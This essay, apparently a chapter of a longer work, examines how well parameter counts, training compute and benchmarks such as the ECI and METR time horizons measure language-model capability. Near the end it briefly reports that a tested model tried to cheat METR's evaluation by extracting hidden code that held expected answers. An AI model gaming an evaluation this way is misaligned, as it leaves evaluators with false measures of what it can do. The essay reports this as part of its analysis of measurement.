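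Moravec also thought that a computer's memory should be roughly proportional to its speed. Useful computers had long had about one megabyte for each million instructions per second, and his two estimates for the brain fitted the same ratio. He knew of exceptions, such as video processors, which have little memory for their speed. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B are a more extreme exception. Each runs at about 10^15 operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. At his ratio, each would have a petabyte, 12,500 times as much. Forecasters therefore can't infer how much AI hardware stores from how fast it is.

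### What a parameter can hold

A language model's most important storage is its parameters, and researchers have measured how much information these hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A computer chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from lists of known length, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much there was to learn. It was about 50 bits per person, or 10^9 bits for all 20 million, which happens to equal Landauer's figure for a lifetime.

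Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, the 20 million biographies need about 500 million parameters. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. Putting a marker similar to a website name in front of the useful texts reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

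Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold

7 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 14 × 10^9 bits, or 1.75 gigabytes

of knowledge, and they believe this exceeds the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their belief is quite a loose estimate. They count about 20.5 billion words in those sources, so it allows only 0.7 bits per word. The Hutter Prize programs need several times that to reproduce the actual wording.

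In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings from which they could learn nothing general. Each string had 64 tokens chosen at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers measured how much a model had memorised by subtracting the bits needed to encode the strings with the model's help from the bits needed without it. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

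The level depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave only 0.78 bits per parameter. Applied to Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 20,000 times as large as the largest model in the random-string tests, the various figures give these capacities:

| Bits per parameter | Where the figure comes from | Llama 3.1 405B would hold |
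|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | random labels | 40 gigabytes |
| 1 | biographies, 100 exposures | 51 gigabytes |
| 2 | biographies, 1,000 exposures | 101 gigabytes |
| 3.6 | random strings | 182 gigabytes |
| 16 | size of the file itself | 810 gigabytes |

File size is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model holds. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits left capacity unchanged, though rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

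Llama's training text was roughly 60 terabytes. Even if it were compressed as well as the Wikipedia sample, it would be nearly 40 times as large as the highest estimate in the table. So the model can't be a version of Block's machine that uses its training text as the lookup table.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. Models given little text memorised it and did badly on new text. They began to do better on new text only when the training text exceeded their capacity. The researchers suggest this may be because a full model has to save space by using the same parameters for what many passages have in common. If so, general ability comes partly from having too little storage for the data, and adding parameters without adding data may only increase memorisation.

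### Why parameter counts rank models poorly

A smaller model can outscore a larger one. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than a twentieth of the size and came out four years later, scored 69%. Age isn't the only reason this happens. DeepMind's Chinchilla outscored the same company's Gopher, a model four times its size released only months earlier.

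Parameter counts are a much better guide to how many facts a model knows than to how well it answers questions that require reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among 93 open models, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, size accounted for only 52% of the variation among the 30 models with published scores.

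The 91% is probably somewhat too high. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and he threw out questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. That favours questions on which size helps. He also left out some models that refused too often or that later training had damaged. However, SimpleQA, a factual test that other people wrote, gave nearly the same figure (90%), although for only ten models.

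Even for facts, the relation is loose. When Li used the scores to estimate model sizes, he put Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters, though it has 109 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model at about 490 billion. The method underestimates the size of a cautious model that declines to answer.

Mixtures of experts complicate the comparison further because they have two parameter counts, total and active. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. It has two and a half times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but less than a twelfth as many active ones. Kimi is more capable, but it is also 18 months newer and Moonshot trained it to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show which count is the better measure of capability.

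In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count is a better measure of stored knowledge than the number of parameters active for each token. In the biography experiments, a model with 32 experts used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total. Among Li's 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters for 41%. However, the computation needed for each token depends on the active count, so a single parameter count can't show both how much such a model can store and how much it computes.

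### More capability per parameter

Models of a fixed size have also been getting better. A group at Tsinghua University measured how fast in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define the density of a model as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the number that a reference series of models would need for the same performance. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives the result of the group's fit to 29 open models: density has doubled about every 3.3 months. That is about twelvefold in a year, so a model of 6 billion parameters would match one of 70 billion from the year before.

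At that rate, the conversion from parameter count to capability would have to be revised every few months, so parameter count would badly fail the test of stability. The exact rate is doubtful because it depends on benchmarks, and developers may have tuned their newer models to them. The Tsinghua group acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a language model's absolute capability, so it measures density relative to reference models.

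The law doesn't seem to hold for facts. Li tested whether newer models stored more facts than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. By his calculation, a density that doubles every three and a half months should have added about 1.3 percentage points a month, but he found a gain of 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Li's explanation is that with better training, a model can learn a shorter way to carry out a procedure, such as a method of proof, but can't shorten an arbitrary fact, such as the year in which someone founded a museum.

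If the densing law held for everything, a model with about 210 million parameters would match Llama 3.1 405B after three years. At the measured capacity of 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold 53 megabytes of facts, compared with about 100 gigabytes for the larger one.

Very small networks can do well on tasks that require storing few facts. The ARC-AGI puzzle sets, which began with Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, are an example. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 40.3% of the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and beat many commercial language models of its time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive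 Model, which solved 45% with 7 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 58,000 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model makes up for its small storage by reusing the same parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers, updates the scratchpad several times, revises the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times.

These networks can only solve grid puzzles, and they had help that a general model doesn't get. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, analysed HRM in 2025 and found that most of its performance came from training on the worked examples of the puzzles it had to solve. An ordinary network of similar size did almost as well in its place, and HRM's score fell to 32% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden. The Tiny Recursive Model learns in much the same way, and it scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose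 model, had reached about 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

### The world's storage

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, added up the capacity of about 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks. They measured it in bytes after the best available compression, so that wasteful formats wouldn't inflate the total. The world could store 2.6 exabytes (2.6 × 10^18 bytes) in 1986 and 295 exabytes in 2007, about 110 times as much. General-purpose computing capacity grew about 21,000-fold over the same period, so storage and computing would give very different estimates of how much more capable machines had become.

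Much of the stored information had little to do with thinking. Analogue videotape held most of the total in 1986, and about three quarters of the capacity was still analogue in 2000. The totals also measure how much the devices could hold, and a million copies of the same film count a million times.

The growth in storage did matter for AI in one respect, since developers could hardly have trained language models on web text before people had put so much text on computers. But they needed little storage. Llama's 60 terabytes would have filled about one five-millionth of the world's storage in 2007, while Block's machine would have needed over 300 billion times the world's storage that year to handle a second exchange. Each further exchange requires 10^15 times more storage, and at the pace of 1986 to 2007, the world's storage would take about 150 years to grow that much.

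## How well training compute predicts test scores

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so it might do better on the ordering test than parameter count. Researchers have looked for a link between compute and test scores in controlled experiments that vary compute and in records of models that companies have released.

### Predicting loss

During training, developers track a model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss is closely related to bits per character, which researchers use to measure compression.

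Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as training compute C grew:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant that depends on the training text and how the program splits it into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and developers use them to predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones.

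The law assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on size, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for each tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their methods was to fit the formula

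loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer on a fixed budget can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other.

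DeepMind tested this conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher, although a ranking by training compute would have put the two models level.

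The two groups disagreed partly because they tuned their small models differently. To test how much tuning matters, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as how far each update changes the parameters. With 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are easier to tune. At 134 million parameters, 28% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 8% at 4 million.

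Scaling laws describe the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. A developer who divides the compute badly between model size and training data, or chooses poor training settings, gets a worse model from the same amount of compute.

### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose a maths problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of such problems, one at 95% solves 36%, and one at 99% solves 82%. So small, steady improvements in prediction can produce a sudden jump in the score. This makes the score hard to forecast but doesn't change the models' ranking. Tasks on which models with lower loss score worse are a bigger problem for ranking.

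Both kinds of irregularity are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell, rose before falling, scattered widely or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity depends on the experimental set-up. One test of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although both groups used some of the same training texts.

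Which models score better at a given loss can also depend on the text used to measure that loss. Gadre and colleagues, whose study supplied the 46 tasks, trained some models on a collection of web text called C4 and others on a collection called RedPajama, then tested them with questions about conversations. Lourie and colleagues compared the results and found that the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

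The link is closer when models share their training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have much the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. But companies train on different data and mostly keep it secret, so the finding doesn't help much in comparing their models.

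### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, bypassed loss and compared training compute directly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

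Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of y, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. The 30 months are divided into three periods, and the period term captures improvements that all developers share. The developer term is the average advantage of one company's models, and the remainder is what is specific to a single model.

They estimated β at 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% would then score

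1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.789)) ≈ 69%

with the same developer, period and remainder. Newer methods helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. A model from the last period did as well as one from the first with 7.5 times the compute.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. The researchers calculated these shares by adding compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. The full regression left 47% of the variation across all 809 models unexplained.

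Training compute explained a third of the variation in test scores, which is not much for a proposed measure of capability, but it probably explains somewhat more across separate training runs. Most of the data came from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the models were versions of 211 base models. The researchers recorded each version as having the same training data as its base model, so compute can't explain any of the differences between versions of the same base model.

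Even within a single company, models differed greatly in how well they used compute. After allowing for the period, the models at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute for a given score than those at the 10th. In log-odds, the gap is

log₁₀(41) × 0.789 ≈ 1.27

which would raise a score of 50% to about 78%, more than ten times the compute would. Some of this gap may not be true efficiency, because the remainder also includes specialisation, tuning for the exam and errors in the compute figures.

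This spread gives a rough estimate of the chance that, of two models from the same company and period, the one with more compute scores higher. If the remainders follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles means a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, and the chance is as follows:

| Ratio of training compute | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
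|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

Training compute is therefore a good guide to which of two models will score higher when one used a hundred times as much as the other, but it is little better than chance when one used only twice as much. It should be less reliable for comparing models from different companies, because companies also differ in their average efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently.

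Training compute predicts scores even less well across models of different ages. The least compute used to train a major developer's model that reached 15% on the exam fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens, then training it a little more. By the 6ND formula, the larger model alone took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan UL2, so the 50-fold reduction applies only to a developer that already has the larger model.

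### The "80–90%" at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This figure applies to the scores of individual top models, whereas the 32% applies to differences among hundreds of models. They took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each one's log-odds into parts due to compute, period and developer, plus a remainder. Compute made up 77% of the total for the older model and 88% for the newer one.

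These shares depend on where the count starts, because a logarithmic scale for compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run by modern standards. If it started at 10^22 FLOP, they would give 52% and 81%. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure how accurately compute predicts frontier scores.

The change between the two top models is more informative because the starting point cancels out. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold.

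| Part | Contribution to the gain in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain, and the newer model did worse than the regression predicts for its compute. But this calculation applies a single β to models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed only the larger models of major developers, β was 0.467. With that β, 5,000 times the compute adds 1.7, about two thirds of the gain. The smaller β could mean that returns to compute diminish for larger models, or that the compute figures for those models are less accurate.

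### Guessing the compute of closed models

Companies such as OpenAI no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models, so for 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that tracks language models. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. When they excluded the 16 models, compute still contributed most to progress at the frontier, and the top model of the last period became DeepSeek-V3, whose developer publishes its size and how much data it was trained on.

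Even for that model, the compute figure is doubtful. The researchers put it at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The usual count for such models includes only those parameters and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less. With the same β, compute's contribution to the log-odds gain since Llama 2 70B falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The overcount may also help explain why DeepSeek looks so inefficient next to Microsoft.

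Random errors in compute estimates usually weaken their correlation with test scores, so better data might strengthen it. Systematic errors can inflate the correlation, for example when people guess the size of a closed model partly from how capable it seems.

### Compute or the calendar

The models trained with the most compute are mostly also the newest, and newer models benefit from better methods and data. A correlation between compute and scores can therefore be partly due to these improvements.

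Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did no better than guessing, so their scores couldn't be used to rank them. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, they rose by about 17 points but varied much more around the trend. On both tests, recent models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 outscored older models trained with the same compute. The data also left out many of the best models because there were no compute estimates for them.

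The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Compute accounted for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but release date accounted for more. For example, Qwen2 72B had a much longer horizon than the older GPT-3.5, with roughly the same compute.

That doesn't necessarily make release date a better measure of capability than compute, because release date reflects compute, methods and data together, and METR mostly tests frontier models, which have similar amounts of compute at any one time. A commenter on the post suggested that compute would be a much better predictor if developers also trained models of many different sizes. A large and a small model released on the same day have the same release date but usually different amounts of training compute.

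*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. Anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of AI papers, would also fit the horizons well, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of other trends.

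The researchers compared models within a family because these share a release date and methods but differ in compute. Their 30 data points came from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each family its own starting level on each test, compute accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Meta had given all its Llama models the same training text instead of increasing model size and data together. When the researchers corrected for this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the share rose to 95%.

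This is much better evidence that compute itself raises scores, but it comes from only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores rather than direct measurements. Meta also used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, which probably made the effect of compute look smaller than it was.

The wide range of compute also helps explain such high percentages. In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, the 95th percentile of compute was 1,321 times the 5th. Among one company's models from a single period, compute would account for about 69% of the variation in log-odds if it varied that widely, but only about 19% if it varied tenfold, even with the same effect on each model. The range among this year's leading models is usually closer to tenfold.

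### Models that reason before answering

The evidence has a large gap for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them because they had no figures for how much compute the models used to answer. Including them didn't change the share of the variation that compute explained, which is unsurprising for ten models among more than 800. However, with them included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute.

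Excluding reasoning models matters more now than it did in early 2025. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but by only 6 points a year without them. A regression that excludes reasoning models therefore misses more than half of the recent progress at the frontier.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) covers 19 open models on a narrow set of tasks. The type of training alone accounted for 86% of the variation in success and mattered more than the number of parameters. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the researchers limited the base models to a single token while the others could write out their reasoning. It also does not directly show how training compute affects success.

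A much larger study covers open models released up to March 2026. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing evaluations and tested more than 2,000 further models, including the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, which contain reasoning models. They estimated the score people can reach by further training a base model that took a given amount of compute, defined as the score that only the top 2% of the resulting models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5.

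Base models with no further training often scored lower than others that took less compute. The upper limit of scores after further training followed compute much more consistently. Zhang and colleagues fitted this limit with an S-shaped curve that can't slope downwards, so the curve's rise is not in itself evidence that scores increase with compute. They also tested whether curves fitted to models from one period held for models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

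A horizontal line that ignored compute also did fairly well, which makes the curve's result less impressive. The horizontal line's average error in coverage was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. On a stricter score that also includes how far models lie from the predicted line, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth.

The researchers estimate that the best 13-billion-parameter models could score 3% on MATH Level 5 at the start of the data and 94% by the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, the estimate for models of the same size rose from 15% to 52%. An old ranking by compute would therefore have become outdated much faster for maths than for knowledge.

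Zhang and colleagues used the top 2% of models instead of the single best one because outliers are common. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, which its developer named Benchmaxx, scored 48% on MATH Level 5. The next best model with the same base, and so the same pre-training compute, scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but mention leaked test questions and tuning to the benchmark as possibilities.

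## How much capability a tenfold growth in compute buys

Training compute is a fairly reliable guide to which of two models is more capable when one took a hundred times as much as the other. Forecasters want to know how much more capable the next tenfold increase will make AI, which is a harder question. They can answer it only if capability has a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

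### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, the numbers only give an order. For example, geologists rate minerals from 1 to 10 by which minerals they can scratch, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but instruments that measure hardness directly show a bigger gap between those two than between 1 and 9. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is a convention, so the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none, so multiples are meaningful too.

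Compute is measured on a ratio scale, so a training run that used twice as many FLOP as another also used twice as many petaflop/s-days. "Twice the capability" would require a ratio scale for capability, and even "ten more units of capability for each tenfold increase in compute" requires an interval scale.

The ECI has no true zero, and its intervals depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's FAQ for the index, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability (before Epoch AI rescales the numbers), and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and put the models in the same order, but with different gaps between them.

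Ho and colleagues chose the curve partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as compute grows or time passes. So if the ECI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, some of that straightness comes from the choice of curve.

A time horizon measures task length on a ratio scale, because it has a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. It measures capability on a ratio scale only if a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as capable.

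### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters grew more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Training compute can grow faster than hardware performance partly because developers have also been training for longer.

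METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days across the series starting with GPT-2 in 2019. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Performance of the leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times |
| ECI frontier, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 points |
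| METR's 50% time horizon, since 2019 | 3.6 times |
| METR's 50% time horizon, since 2024 | 17 times |

The yearly factors for the time horizon are calculated from METR's doubling times. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, so Colossus 2 has about 94 times the capacity used for that run.

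The ECI rises by a steady number of points each year while the time horizon grows exponentially, but the two largely measure the same progress. If a 5-point rise still corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is between METR's two figures.

The apparent gain from one Claude model to the next depends heavily on the scale used. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If hours measured capability, the gain between these two models would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the score rose 5 points, from 150 to 155, about the same as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Gemini 2.0 Flash that December.

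METR's method helps to explain why its numbers multiply. It fits the formula

chance of success = σ(slope × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. The logarithm of h has the same role here as capability has in the ECI. In practice, a model's horizon doubles for roughly every 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks that it solves, so exponential growth in hours is close to linear growth in the share of tasks solved. People also need disproportionately more time as a task gets harder for them. Someone might spend a second on a multiplication they know by heart and weeks on an exam question for doctoral students. So the exponential may say as much about how long people take over hard tasks as it does about AI.

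One argument for measuring capability in hours is that employers pay for work by the hour, and a system that can do a two-day job may be worth much more to them than one that can do a two-hour job. But METR's tasks are neater than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its models internally. The length of real research tasks that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

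The newest horizon estimates are also too imprecise to support many conclusions. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has few tasks that long, and the completion times for some of them are guesses. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

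### Twenty points for each tenfold increase?

Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude, because 10^0.7 is about 5. It is tempting to divide one growth rate by the other:

14 points a year ÷ 0.7 orders of magnitude a year = 20 points per tenfold increase

Uncertainty in the compute figure widens this estimate only to a range of 18 to 23 points. Using a different period or measure changes it much more.

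| Growth rates used | A tenfold increase in compute goes with |
|---|---|
| ECI since reasoning models, training compute | 20 points |
| ECI of non-reasoning models, training compute | 9 points |
| ECI since reasoning models, performance of clusters | 35 points |
| Time horizon since 2019, training compute | 6 times the task length |
| Time horizon since 2024, training compute | 58 times the task length |

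The rows that use training compute assume it grew at its average rate throughout. If so, a tenfold increase has accompanied a gain of more than twice as many points since reasoning models arrived as it did before. This calculation attributes to compute the effects of everything else that changed, including the new way of training models to reason.

The tests changed too. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate good models from slightly worse ones more sharply than older benchmarks, and many cover maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The statistical fit can correct for these differences only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. So some of the acceleration in the ECI may be due to the choice of tests.

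Dividing capability growth by compute growth can be badly misleading, as events at Anthropic show. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of the company's internal data, which ran from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. The division would suggest that each tenfold increase in compute had become twice as effective, when the company had mainly sped up its research by using AI.

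METR called its figures very uncertain. It also noted that they come from tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion.

Meta's Llama families give a better estimate, because the models in each family share their methods and training text. The ratio of training compute between two models in a family therefore equals the ratio of their parameter counts. The gains below are calculated from Epoch AI's published ECI scores.

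| Models compared | Ratio of compute | Gain in ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 10 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 8.8 | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B | 5.8 | 3.5 | 5 |

All three are below 20. They may be a little low, since Meta didn't increase the training data along with model size and used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones. The drop from 15 to 5 may reflect diminishing returns, but the scores are too uncertain to show that, because the 90% intervals for the two largest models (120 to 127 and 125 to 131) overlap.

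Another way to correct the division is to count better methods as extra compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with fivefold growth in actual compute, this means effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Fourteen points divided by 1.18 is about 12 points per tenfold increase, close to the Llama figures, though the accuracy of this result depends on the estimated factor of three.

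### Intelligence as a logarithm

Some people go further and argue that intelligence itself grows as the logarithm of effective compute. A version of the argument that appeared online in 2026 starts from the way AI systems master one benchmark after another. Scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve over time, typically rising from under 10% to over 90% in six months to two years. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so for most tests this rise takes between half an order of magnitude and two orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, and about one on average.

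Many modern IQ tests use the same kind of curve. Their designers suppose that the chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shape as a person's IQ rises. For a typical question, the chance goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, though for some questions it takes 25 and for others 70 or more. If one order of magnitude carries AI across a typical test, and 50 IQ points carry people across a typical question, then

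1 order of magnitude of effective compute ≈ 50 IQ points

with 25 to 100 as the plausible range.

On this view, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in intelligence. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would add about 7 IQ points a year. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 900 ÷ 50 = 18 orders of magnitude more compute, or between 9 and 36 over the plausible range. Machines with IQs in the thousands may then be physically impossible. But this isn't necessarily reassuring, because a lead of 100 points could be enough to win almost any contest of wits and would take only about two orders of magnitude more compute.

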